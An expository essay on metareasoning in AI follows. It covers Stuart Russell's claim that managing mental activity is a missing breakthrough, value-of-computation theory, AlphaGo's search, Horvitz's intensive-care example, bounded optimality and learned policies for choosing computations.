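# Metareasoning as a missing breakthrough in AI, and what test-time compute supplied

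## Russell's claim that machines must learn to manage their own thinking

Metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, is how an agent decides which computations to perform and when to stop thinking and act. Any agent that thinks before it acts has to make these decisions, whether it is a chess player, a chess program or a robot. The theory treats a computation as an action like any other. It uses resources, mostly time, and its benefit is the better decision it may lead to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on the theory from the late 1980s with his student Eric Wefald, and Eric Horvitz published on the same idea in 1990.

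Russell gave metareasoning a much larger role in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers about how AI might develop and how people could keep control of it. He listed four conceptual breakthroughs that stood between the AI of the day and human-level AI. One was managing mental activity, which means that an agent controls its own computation and directs its thinking to what improves its decisions. Starting in 2024, developers released language models that reason at length before they answer, and these models appeared to have the missing capability. Whether they do depends a good deal on exactly what Russell thought was missing.

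A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word. The model writes by picking a token, appending it and computing again, so a longer text takes more computation. Intermediate text that the model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Developers can improve a chain of thought by reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries things, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high ones. A reasoning model is a language model that has been trained this way and writes a long chain of thought before answering. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

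Theorists of metareasoning also distinguish two levels of thinking. At the object level, an agent thinks about the problem itself, such as what happens if Black plays a particular move. At the metalevel, it decides how to think about the problem, such as whether to examine that move again or stop and play. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out a formal version in which the metalevel choices are all the computations the agent could perform, plus one action that ends deliberation and commits the agent to act on its current beliefs.

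### The four missing breakthroughs

Russell usually declined to predict when superintelligent AI would arrive, partly because he thought the date depended on ideas nobody had had yet. He argued that more money, data and computing power would not be enough, since a faster machine only gives the wrong answer sooner. He imagined the leading experts working as one team with unlimited resources to combine the best ideas of 2019 into a single system, and he expected that system to fail in the real world. Researchers could learn from the ways it would fail which problems they still had to solve.

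Russell began with language and common sense. Programs could extract simple facts from clear sentences, but they could not build up knowledge by reading. His example was NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University project that read English text on the web from 2010 to 2018 and acquired more than 120 million beliefs. NELL assigned high confidence to only 3 percent of them, and human experts regularly had to remove nonsense, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as United States.

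The next breakthrough on Russell's list was the cumulative learning of concepts and theories. Physicists could interpret the signal they detected in 2015 from two merging black holes because earlier scientists had developed concepts such as mass and gravitation. Deep learning systems worked mostly from data, and they had no good way to decide which inputs matter for a new problem or to invent new concepts and build on them.

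Russell considered discovering actions the most important of the four. People plan at many levels at once. A doctorate takes about a trillion muscle commands, but a student plans steps such as finding a supervisor and getting a visa, and fills in the details later. Planning programs could do something similar if humans supplied the hierarchy of abstract actions, but no one knew how a machine could construct that hierarchy itself. A robot that can only send currents to its motors would have to discover that standing up is useful.

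Managing mental activity was the last of the four problems on Russell's list. He wrote that once researchers had solved these problems there might be more, "but not very many more", and after discussing all four he said it was not obvious that anything else of great significance was missing. He added that the only way to be sure was to build the system and see.

In *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, a getAbstract interview about the book, Russell listed the same four breakthroughs in slightly different words. He described discovering actions as reasoning and planning over long time scales, and again called it the most important. He described managing mental activity as the ability of systems to direct their own computation "so that what they think about is useful for what they need to do". In this description he judged the ability by the relevance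 of what a system thinks about, and didn't mention how long it thinks.

The two abilities depend on each other, which may explain the ranking. A machine without abstract actions can plan only in motor commands, so looking fifty steps ahead covers just a few seconds, however well it chooses its computations. Conversely, a large library of abstract actions gives an agent far more possible plans than it can examine. Russell expected a system with both abilities to be a formidable decision maker, without the small short-term memory and slow hardware that limit people.

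### One kind of computation, done many times

Russell wrote that people have to learn how to think, just as they learn to walk or play the piano. He added that managing the brain is in some ways harder than managing the body, because the brain has more moving parts and they move faster. He then turned to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. For each move, AlphaGo performs millions or billions of units of computation, and each unit involves choosing which part of the tree of possible continuations to explore next.

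Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how an early version of the program makes that choice. The search runs as a long series of simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, and at every position *s* along the way it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

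Q is the average result of all earlier simulations that went through the move. P is a neural network's estimate, before any search, of how likely a strong player is to choose the move, and N is the number of visits so far. A move with P = 0.4 starts with a bonus proportional to 0.4, which falls to a tenth of its initial size after nine visits. From then on, whether the program selects the move depends mostly on its results. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program can add a new position there. It scores the position at the edge by blending a second network's estimate of who will win with the outcome of one quick playout to the end of the game. It then includes that score in the average for every move on the path and begins the next simulation. When the search is over, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

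In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Stuart Russell*, 2018), Russell explained that the purpose of thinking is to change one's mind about what to do, so a computation that cannot change the decision is worthless. Suppose a player has one move that certainly leads to a draw and another that probably loses but might win. More thought about the first move is useless because its value is already known. The second looks worse on average but deserves more thought because it might turn out to be better. An algorithm should therefore consider both how good a move looks and how uncertain its value is. AlphaGo does this approximately by adding a shrinking bonus to each move's average value.

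In *Human Compatible*, Russell credited AlphaGo with a reasonable scheme for managing its own computation, which he said was possible because every unit of computation is of the same kind. Averages and visit counts are enough to compare simulations because every simulation returns the same sort of result, a score for a position.

Russell had said earlier, in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, that AlphaGo also learned part of this control. He described the program as learning to control its own deliberations so that it reaches good moves with less computation. The account by Silver and colleagues partly supports him. AlphaGo learned the estimates that steer its search, but people designed the rule that combines them, and the training did not reward using less computation. The network that supplies P learned to predict the moves of human experts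 in 30 million positions. Reinforcement learning then improved a second version through games of self-play, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This version beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games but was a worse guide for the search. The DeepMind team guessed that this was because human players consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the stronger network concentrated on the single best one.

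When Ford asked what general AI still lacked, Russell named the understanding of language and the ability to operate over long timescales. He did not mention control of thinking. The later list does not necessarily mean he changed his mind, since the book, too, treats control over a single kind of computation as a solved problem. The book adds to his earlier answer the case of an agent with many kinds of computation.

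### Many kinds of computation, done a few times

Russell estimated that Lee Sedol probably does no more than a few thousand units of computation per move, while AlphaGo does millions or billions. But Lee's units are of a different kind. He divides the board into subgames and works out how they interact. He recognises possible goals, makes plans out of abstract actions such as keeping a group of stones alive, and then thinks about how to achieve a particular goal. He can also dismiss a whole class of moves at once because none of them answers a serious threat. Russell judged that AlphaGo is probably efficient compared with programs that use the same unit of computation, but probably extremely inefficient compared with other kinds of program.

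These figures are one expert's guess, and nobody can directly count the units of thought in a Go player's head. AlphaGo's victory is a bigger problem for the argument. Russell told the Lex Fridman Podcast that researchers had once expected Go to force them to imitate the human method of breaking the board into loosely connected parts. He had looked forward to this because daily life has the same structure. A person typing a paper need not decide in which order to buy milk and butter, but does need to finish before the shops close. Progress on Go would then have been progress on real-world problems. Instead, AlphaGo's design was not very different from that of the chess computer Deep Blue, or even Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, and Russell found this "a little bit disappointing".

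Learned judgement now did much of what search had done. Silver and colleagues tested their reinforcement-learned network, without search, against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The network won 85 percent of the games. Varied and well-organised thinking was therefore one route to strong play in Go, but developers found another that did not require it.

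Russell was certain that an architecture as simple as AlphaGo's could not work in the real world, where an agent's decisions have consequences over billions of primitive steps, with an almost unlimited number of possible actions at each. Such an agent needs the variety of Lee Sedol's thinking, and "we simply don't know how to organize such complex and varied computational activity". Russell's central claim is that machines must organize many kinds of thinking, which involves more than thinking longer or knowing when to stop.

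In Appendix A of the same book, Russell defines metareasoning and gives a one-sentence rule for it: do the computations with the highest expected improvement in the decision, and stop when that improvement no longer justifies more computation. He adds that no fancy algorithm is necessary. This does not contradict his admission of ignorance elsewhere in the book, because the rule requires an estimate of what each computation is worth, and he offered no way to get one for a mixture of subgame analyses, goals and plans.

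### Five requirements

Russell asks for five separable things across the passage on mental activity and the appendix. He states most of them together in a few sentences, so the division into five is this report's.

1. Stop in time. The passage only implies this, by asking for good decisions as quickly as possible, while the appendix states it outright. The older theory builds it in: in *Selecting Computations* (2012), by Hay, Russell and colleagues, the agent chooses at every step between another computation and stopping. In the tournament by which DeepMind measured AlphaGo, every program had about five seconds per move, so the main stopping decision came from outside.

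2. Divide effort among problems. A Go program has one position in front of it. An agent in the world could think about anything and can afford to think about very little of it. Russell's example is a driver who sees a moose walk into the road, and for whom this is no moment to consider whether to trade euros for pounds.

3. Choose among kinds of thinking. The driver could imagine possible futures one after another, as AlphaGo does. It is quicker to work backwards from the goal of not hitting the moose, which leaves three options: swerve left, swerve right or brake. Picking the method is a decision in its own right, and it comes before any choice of what to compute within the method.

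4. Build on the results. AlphaGo adds each score to a running average. No average can combine the finding that one group of stones is safe with the discovery of a threat on the other side of the board, and Russell counted the integration of such results among the things nobody knew how to arrange.

5. Learn to do all this. When Russell's father taught him chess he explained the rules, and gave him no procedure for deciding which lines to examine. People acquire that skill anyway. In the appendix Russell calls the acquisition natural and effortless, and suspects that the brain applies something like the general rule to each new game.

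The requirement to learn also gives the strongest reason to doubt that a breakthrough is missing. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's own research centre, summarised the book for the Alignment Newsletter, which reports on AI safety research. He described managing mental activity as the metacognition an agent needs "to prioritize what to think about next", but argued that powerful AI might come from learning alone, without the conceptual breakthroughs on Russell's list. He took this to be the implicit belief behind the research agendas of OpenAI and DeepMind. A capable machine may still have to manage its thinking on Shah's view, but a training process might find a method that works without researchers first understanding one well enough to write it down. Russell's own comparison with walking and the piano gives the objection some support, since a child learns to walk without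 a theory of walking.

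## What a computation is worth

To follow Russell's rule for choosing computations, an agent has to estimate how much a computation will improve its decision before running it. The theory of metareasoning defines the value of computation as the expected improvement in a decision from one more computation, minus the value of the resources it uses.

The idea came out of decision theory. According to *Selecting Computations*, Howard worked out in 1966 what information is worth to someone making a decision, and Matheson applied the same reasoning to computation in 1968. The British mathematician I. J. Good independently proposed that same year that a chess program could control its search this way. Good also distinguished two standards of rationality. Type I rationality means obeying the axioms of decision theory however much thinking that takes, while Type II rationality takes into account the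 time and effort spent thinking. A chess player who runs out of time while looking for the perfect move fails only by the Type II standard. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman date the distinction between the two types to a paper Good published in 1952.

Two groups turned the idea into working programs in the late 1980s. Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, wanted medical systems that could cope with emergencies. His paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987, posted online in 2013) splits the value of a computation into the benefit of a better answer and the harm done by computing it, mostly through delay. Russell and Wefald worked on game-playing programs and set out their general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in a book, *Do the Right Thing*.

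### The formula and the stopping rule

Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the chapter of that book in which Russell and Wefald derive their formula. With the expectation written out, the value of a computation S is

V(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|).

Here α is the action the agent would take if it stopped thinking now, and α_S is the action it would take after doing S. U is utility, a number for how good an action's outcome is for the agent. The agent cannot know the result of S in advance, so E averages over the possible results, weighted by probability. |S| is the time S takes, and TC converts that time into a loss of utility.

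The agent estimates both utilities inside the brackets using what it knows after the computation. Suppose it thinks its favourite action, α, is worth 10, and the computation shows that α is worth 2 and a rival is worth 5. The agent now expects 5 instead of 10, but the computation has gained it 3, because otherwise it would have chosen α and got 2. The expected benefit is never negative, since an agent that learns nothing useful can stick with α. A computation is therefore a bad idea only when the time and resources it uses outweigh that benefit.

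*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990, posted online in 2013) gives the rule that goes with the formula. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive value. Then it takes the action that looks best.

An agent must choose between option A, which is worth 10 for certain, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 18 or 0. B is worth 9 on average, so without further thought the agent picks A. If a computation first revealed B's true worth, the agent would switch to B when it was worth 18, gaining 8, and keep A when B was worth 0, gaining nothing. The agent could then expect 14 on average instead of 10, so the computation is worth 4 minus the value of the time and computing resources it uses. The agent should run the computation if those resources are worth 1, but just take A if they are worth 5.

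The value of the computation depends on how likely B is to turn out better than A, and by how much. If B were worth either 8 or 10, its average would still be 9, but finding out which could never give the agent a reason to prefer B to A. The computation would then be worthless even if it took almost no time.

Most computations are also less reliable than this one. Suppose that each check of B subtracts 1 from the agent's result and gives the right answer only three times in four. A report of 18 raises B's expected worth to 13.5, and a report of 0 lowers it to 4.5. The agent switches to B only after a report of 18, so its expected result is 11.75 before the subtraction, and the check is worth a net 0.75. After a report of 18, a second independent check would add only 0.375, which is less than the 1 it subtracts. After a report of 0, a second check could not raise B's expected worth above A's.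 The agent therefore stops after one check in either case, although it is still unsure what B is worth.

The value of examining one option can also depend on options the computation doesn't examine. *Selecting Computations* gives an example with a risky option worth −1.5 or 1.5, a steadier one worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third whose value the agent already knows. If the third is very poor, the agent should examine the risky option first, because the steadier one beats the risky one's average at either value, so examining it wouldn't change the choice. If the third is worth 1, the agent should examine the steadier option first, because that raises the expected value of its choice by 0.375, compared with 0.25 for the risky one. An agent therefore can't rank its computations by scoring each option in isolation.

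Hay, Russell and their co-authors used this theory to criticise the search rules of Go programs, many of which came from the mathematics of bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines, and every pull has real consequences. Because a simulated move has no such consequences and takes about the same amount of computation whether it is good or bad, bandit rules examine options that currently look weak too rarely. They also don't specify when to stop, because the mathematics assumes an endless series of pulls. AlphaGo's selection rule belongs to this family.

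### Why one step at a time is not enough

The formula is easiest to apply if the agent treats each computation as the last one before it acts. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called this the single-step assumption, used it to build a program, and showed that it does not hold in general.

A variant of the example shows why. Option A is still worth 10, but B is now worth 18 if two hidden bits match and 0 if they differ. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can run one computation to reveal the first bit and another to reveal the second, and each subtracts 1 from its payoff. After either computation, the other bit is still equally likely to match or not, so B is still worth 9 on average and the agent still prefers A. Judged singly, each computation has a benefit of 0 and a value of −1, so the agent runs neither. But running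 both would reveal B's worth, with a benefit of 4 and a value of 2.

The full definition avoids the mistake by including the computations that follow. *Learning to select computations* defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The first bit is then worth 4 minus the cost of two computations, because the agent will go on to compute the second. But the agent now has to know the best way to continue before it can value the next step, and the number of possible continuations grows very quickly.

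A metalevel policy is a rule that picks the next computation, or stops, given the state of the thinking so far. Hay and his co-authors proved that whenever the one-step policy chooses to compute, the optimal policy would too, so the one-step shortcut may stop too early but never too late. They also proved that stopping is right if the one-step policy would stop now and in every state the agent could reach by further computation. The two-bit example doesn't meet this condition, because once the agent knows one bit, the other is worth 4 minus its cost, so the one-step policy would continue.

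*Learning to select computations* adds that the one-step policy is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. The policy goes wrong when computations are worth more together than separately. In the paper's example, an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. One simulation may not make her confident enough to leave a city unevacuated, but two or more might. This seems likely to be common in problems where results build on each other, since a lemma in a proof or an intermediate figure in a budget often changes no decision until it is combined with other results.

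No series of computations can improve a decision by more than immediate, complete knowledge would. In the example of A and B, that limit is 4. Dividing the limit by the utility lost per computation gives an upper bound on how many computations an optimal policy will perform on average. If each computation reduces utility by 1, the bound is four.

The bound applies only to the average. Hay and his co-authors describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. The agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, and what it should do next depends only on the difference between the number of successes and failures. Whenever the two are equal, the agent is back where it began, so if a simulation was worth running at the start, another is worth running now. An unlucky agent can therefore follow the optimal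 policy and still spend more on deciding than the decision was worth. The formula doesn't include what the agent has already spent, so a very long deliberation doesn't by itself prove that the stopping rule is bad.

### Information, interruption and longer thinking

The arithmetic for A and B would be the same if the agent had paid an informant to tell it what B was worth, which is why Matheson could borrow from Howard. But information gives the agent a new fact about the world, whereas a computation works out what the agent's existing knowledge implies. For example, a blood test gives a doctor information, and calculating the probability of a disease from the result is computation. A program with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from further calculation, but it might still need the test.

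Horvitz and his Stanford colleagues made the difference explicit by defining φ, the probability a program would compute if it had time to finish. The evidence already determines φ, but until the program finishes, it can only estimate how likely different values are and how much another minute of work would narrow the range. The researchers called the gain from finishing instantly and without using any resources the expected value of perfect computation.

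An anytime algorithm has a usable answer whenever it is interrupted, and usually a better one the longer it has run. Horvitz wanted such algorithms because computational complexity theory mostly studied how long a program takes to finish, treating unfinished answers as worthless. They make metareasoning much more useful, since there is little point in deciding when to stop if stopping early leaves the agent without an answer. But they don't determine when the agent should stop. AlphaGo's search is an anytime algorithm because the program can play its most-visited move at any point, and in DeepMind's tournament a time limit determined when the search stopped.

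More thinking can also worsen the outcome even as it improves the answer. Horvitz described a system that estimates the probability of a respiratory condition in a patient who is gasping for breath. The estimate gets more precise the longer the system runs, but treatment helps less the later it comes. Multiplying the value of the estimate by a discount for delay gives a curve that rises, peaks and then falls, and the system should stop at the peak.

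The best *method* can change with the urgency too. Horvitz compared a simulation method, which eventually gives precise estimates, with a cruder one that omits less important dependencies and improves faster at the start. Under moderate time pressure, the simulation reaches a higher peak value after the discount for delay. If the patient's oxygen level suddenly drops, the discount steepens and the cruder method becomes the better choice. When time is shorter still, a stored default may be better than anything the system could calculate. The value of computation can therefore guide which method to use as well as when to stop, at least when someone has measured how quickly each method improves.

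### A decision in intensive care

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman worked through a case of this kind. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and the program has to recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she is put on a ventilator she doesn't need, weaning her off it may take a long time, with a high risk of death from a disease such as pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody treats her, she may go into cardiac arrest. The expected utilities of treating and not treating are two straight lines when plotted against the probability of respiratory failure. They cross at a threshold, p*, above which the program should recommend the ventilator.

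Delay hurts this patient only if she is in respiratory failure. In that case the benefit of treatment shrinks with time, until treating her is no better than not treating her. Russell and Wefald's formula doesn't quite fit, because it subtracts the same amount for a minute of thought whether or not she is in respiratory failure. Horvitz and colleagues used a more general version. They took the expected utility of the best decision after more thinking, including the effect of the delay, and subtracted the expected utility of the best decision now. The program alternates between this calculation and the medical one, and acts when the difference is no longer positive.

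The program calculates the probability of respiratory failure with a 37-node belief network, a graph of how findings and bodily states depend on each other. Exact calculation in such networks can take time that grows exponentially with their size, so the group used a method that splits the work into simpler subproblems, 144 in one version, and starts with those likely to matter most. After each subproblem, the program has an upper and a lower bound on the final probability. On a computer of the period, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, reaching about 0.25 after 72 seconds. At roughly 12 seconds per subproblem, all 144 would have taken almost half an hour.

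Suppose that p* is 0.3 and the bounds have narrowed to 0.4 and 0.65. The ventilator is the better choice at every probability in that range, so more calculation would only delay the recommendation. Using sample cases and estimated utilities, the group found that the program could cross the decision threshold well before it finished the calculation, and could get a large fraction of the value of perfect computation early.

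The group called these results preliminary. It tested the program on a hypothetical patient, giving the network single pieces of evidence. The work makes a good case that a program can have computed enough to justify acting long before it reaches the answer. It is weaker evidence that the method would have helped on a real ward, where someone would have had to supply credible estimates of the harm from each minute's delay.

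### Search in Othello

The medical program mainly had to decide when to stop. Russell and Wefald's game programs also had to decide where to look. In Russell's 1990 version for the board game Othello, each computation generates and evaluates one more position in the tree of possible continuations. For a position that bears on a rival to the current best move, the expected benefit is

∫ₐ^∞ p(x)(x − a) dx,

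where a is the value of the current best move and p(x) is the probability density of the rival's value after the computation. The integral starts at a because results below it leave the choice unchanged. Above a, it weights each possible margin of victory by its probability. With B as the rival and A as the current best, it reduces to a half times (18 − 10), which is the 4 calculated earlier. Wherever the integral is zero the program can ignore the position, and Russell derived quick tests for many such cases. The program also needed statistics from Othello on how much the value of a position tends to change when a search looks one move deeper.

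Russell played the program against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Both used the same function to evaluate positions. Against a search two moves deep, each side won 8 games, and Russell's program examined 9,280 positions to alpha-beta's 44,866. Against a search six moves deep, Russell's program won 6 games to 2 and examined 76,371 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4,640,323, about 60 times as many.

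Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger, and Russell had adjusted how heavily his program penalized time until it played at least as well as its opponent. The saving in positions is more impressive, but it doesn't account for the time the program spent calculating each step's value. Russell admitted that the full expression was not easy to evaluate during play, and he simplified it by deriving extra conditions and looking up approximate values in tables.

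The program also valued each step as if it were the last, an assumption that Russell and Wefald had already shown does not hold in general. Their first Othello program made the same assumption, and they reported that it soundly beat alpha-beta while examining significantly fewer positions. The assumption evidently does less harm in Othello than in the example of the two bits, perhaps because a single new position often changes which move looks best.

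Russell wrote that no one should count on deriving a neat expression for the value of a computation in complex real-world decisions. He thought a program could instead learn the value of some types of computation from experience, by recording how much each type had improved its decisions. The program would still need to know which features of a situation to pay attention to, and Russell believed this understanding could only come from "grunt-work" like his own on Othello.

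## Learned rules for choosing what to compute

Russell had to simplify the calculation in his Othello program because working out which position to examine took too long. Any agent with limited time faces the same difficulty. To choose its computations well, it has to estimate what each one is worth, but the estimate is itself a computation and uses some of the same time. The agent therefore has the same reason to choose its estimates carefully, which takes further estimates, and so on without end. An agent that had to justify every computation before running it would never run one, so it has to accept an unjustified choice at some level. It then needs a reason for not doing so at the start, which would have saved the work of estimating.

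Economists met this regress when they tried to describe people who cannot work everything out. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires the person to compute the digit even if that costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of computing without leading to paradox. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, criticized economists who explain imperfect choices by the effort better ones take, but then assume that people pick the best possible way of deciding. If choosing actions perfectly takes too much effort, choosing decision procedures perfectly should too.

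Lipman's own answer was to prove that the levels can end. In a version of his example, a person can take $100, or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. She can also try to test the number before choosing, or buy a book of algorithms that might help. Each new option adds something to be uncertain about, and perhaps a way to reduce the uncertainty. Lipman showed that adding options for long enough produces a set that already contains every available way of resolving the uncertainty about its own members. An ordinary infinite sequence of additions may not be enough, so the proof uses transfinite sequences, which continue past the ordinary infinite ones.

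In the example, only the economist goes through all this, to describe the person's situation completely, and then assumes that the person takes whichever option looks best to her. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that the result no longer resembles a problem that a limited agent faces, because each further level takes much more work to solve and soon adds very little. The proof shows that a theory of limited rationality can be consistent, but it is less useful to an engineer, because a machine still needs a way to find the option that looks best.

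In daily life people stop after a level or two of deciding how to decide. Han-Ti Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), says the problem is to explain why stopping there is rational. Horvitz and his colleague John Breese's practical answer was to work out how much time is worth spending on metareasoning and spend no more than that. Suppose a program needs 60 seconds to solve a problem, and every 5 seconds it spends looking for a better formulation halves the solving time. One round of looking brings the total to 35 seconds, two rounds to 25 and three to 22.5. A fourth round would take 5 seconds and save only 3.75, so the program should spend 15 seconds looking and then start solving.

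Breese and Horvitz applied this kind of analysis in *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (1990, posted online in 2013). A program can group the variables of a belief network in different ways before it calculates, and a good grouping makes the calculation faster. At each point, their program chose between searching for a better grouping and solving the problem with the best one it had found. The benefit depended on how quickly the answer lost value with delay. The method limits the regress but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to estimate how quickly searching improves the grouping.

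### Judging whole programs

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed bounded optimality as a standard of rationality after rejecting three others. Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, which no physical agent can do in a complicated world because computation takes time. Calculative rationality means eventually finding what would have been the right choice at the start. A chess program with this property finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality, their reading of Good's Type II, means running the best sequence of computations for each decision. This leads to the regress, since finding that sequence is often harder than making the decision.

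Their replacement is bounded optimality. An agent is bounded optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that can run on the same machine in the same environment. In symbols, the program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on M,

where M is the machine, E is the set of environments the agent may meet, weighted by probability, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l there. Take chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which is 2²⁶ bits. The memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Far fewer of them play legal chess, and at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules. That program is bounded optimal, whether or not anyone can find it.

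The definition stops the regress because it counts the time a program spends on metareasoning as part of its performance and requires no further justification. If the time spent on estimates lowers a program's performance more than the estimates raise it, a program without them scores higher. Designers or a learning process can find the best program before the agent has to act.

A bounded-optimal program may do no metareasoning at all. Russell and Subramanian illustrated this with a mail-sorting machine that has to read the address on each letter before the next letter arrives. In their numerical example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline always comes after 8 seconds, the best program runs the slowest procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes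 in time only 30 percent of the time, so its expected value is 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time, so its expected value is 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. The designer can work this out in advance and install the right procedure, so the machine doesn't have to choose one itself.

Russell and Subramanian could construct provably optimal programs only for very simple machines, and they said they were not yet ready to name the best chess program. For harder cases they suggested a weaker standard, which a program meets if it would do as well as any other program when given a machine faster by some fixed factor. They expected the details of the best designs to be "rather arcane" and thought learning would play a large part in finding those designs.

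### Thinking as a series of moves

*Selecting Computations* gives a learner a precise target by describing an agent's thinking as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The model consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. The states are usually situations in the world, such as a robot's position. In a metalevel decision process, they are the agent's beliefs, given the results of its computations so far. The actions are computations, plus one that ends deliberation. Each computation has a reward of −c, its cost, and stopping has a reward equal to the expected utility of the option that looks best at that point. The value of following a metalevel policy π from state s is therefore

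V^π(s) = E[maxᵢ μᵢ(S_N) − cN],

where N is the number of computations the agent performs, S_N is its state when it stops, and μᵢ is the expected utility of option i in that state.

Suppose an agent can choose between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It can simulate the uncertain option, but each run subtracts 0.01 from its payoff. Its state is the number of simulated successes and failures so far. At the start, both options have an expected value of 0.5. One success raises the uncertain option's expected value to 2/3. One failure lowers it to 1/3, and the agent would then take the other option, which is still worth 0.5. Simulating once and then stopping is worth about 0.573 after subtracting the 0.01, compared with 0.5 for stopping immediately.

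A metalevel policy for this problem is a table that says whether to simulate or stop for every possible pair of counts. Hay and his co-authors proved that at a cost of 0.01, the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations. The table then needs only 276 entries, and a computer can fill it in by working backwards from the longest deliberations. A policy can also be random, and *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) allows one that gives each computation a probability.

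The table grows very quickly. With five uncertain options and up to 24 simulations, there are about 131 million combinations of counts, and with 25 options there are more than 10¹⁹. The agent also can't avoid this problem by valuing each computation separately, as the example of the two bits showed.

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), studied agents that plan while the world changes around them, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They proved that the time needed to choose optimally between thinking and acting is at most polynomial in the time the agent's planner needs to solve the original problem. They still concluded that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical". It takes appreciably longer than planning, which brings back the regress. Setting up the metalevel problem may also require running the planner to the end,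 and by then the agent has already solved the original problem. The agent would also have to know beforehand how each step of planning will change its plan.

Designers can write policies by hand that need less computation. Hay and his co-authors modified the Go program Pachi so that it chose the first move of each simulation using a rough estimate of the value of another simulation. It stopped simulating when that estimate fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, this version won 64 percent of its games against standard Pachi. Its advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations per move, and the researchers had to find a good threshold by experiment.

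### Learning the policy from experience

Frederick Callaway, Falk Lieder and their colleagues had a program learn the policy instead. With the method in *Learning to select computations*, the program gives each computation the score

w₁·VOI₁ + w₂·VPI + w₃·VPI_sub − w₄·cost.

VOI₁ is the benefit of running the computation and then stopping, and VPI is the benefit of complete knowledge. Both are easier to calculate than the full value of a computation, and the true benefit should lie between them. VPI_sub is the benefit of complete knowledge about only the things the computation bears on. The first three weights add up to 1, and w₄ can be larger than 1 to allow for the cost of later computations. The program runs the computation with the highest score and stops when no score is positive. The learning algorithm finds good weights by running many complete episodes of thinking and deciding, averaging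 the net reward, and using the results to pick the next weights to try.

The group tested the method on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, the program could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. The learned policy came within 5.2 percent of the best possible result at every penalty for computation. In problems with two to five options, the learned policy averaged 0.6535, compared with 0.6596 for the optimal policy, 0.60 for a policy that values each computation as if it were the last, and 0.20 for one that always computes for as long as it can.

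The planning problems were trees of future moves with hidden rewards, which the program could reveal at a penalty. The group could calculate the optimal policy only for trees two or three moves deep, where the learned policy achieved 98.4 percent of the optimal result. On deeper trees, for which the calculation would have taken well over six hours, the learned policy still did better than the hand-designed alternatives.

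The group also trained a general-purpose deep reinforcement learning system on the problems with two to five options. It received no prepared measures of benefit and averaged only 0.58, although it practised on more than five times as many episodes. Much of the learned policy's success therefore came from what people already knew about the value of information. These were also toy problems, in which the program had an exact model of its own computations. The exact benefit of complete knowledge would become exponentially harder to calculate as the number of unknowns grew.

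A more realistic simulation included the time spent on metareasoning. The emergency manager from the tornado example has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard. She has one supercomputer, and each simulation of the tornado's effect on a city takes at least 15 minutes. The learned policy needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose the next simulation. Even if choosing took over a thousand times longer, she would have time for at most one fewer simulation. The policy also led to better decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. This is a practical answer to the regress because the most computationally demanding part of metareasoning happens once, during training, which is worthwhile if similar problems come up often enough.

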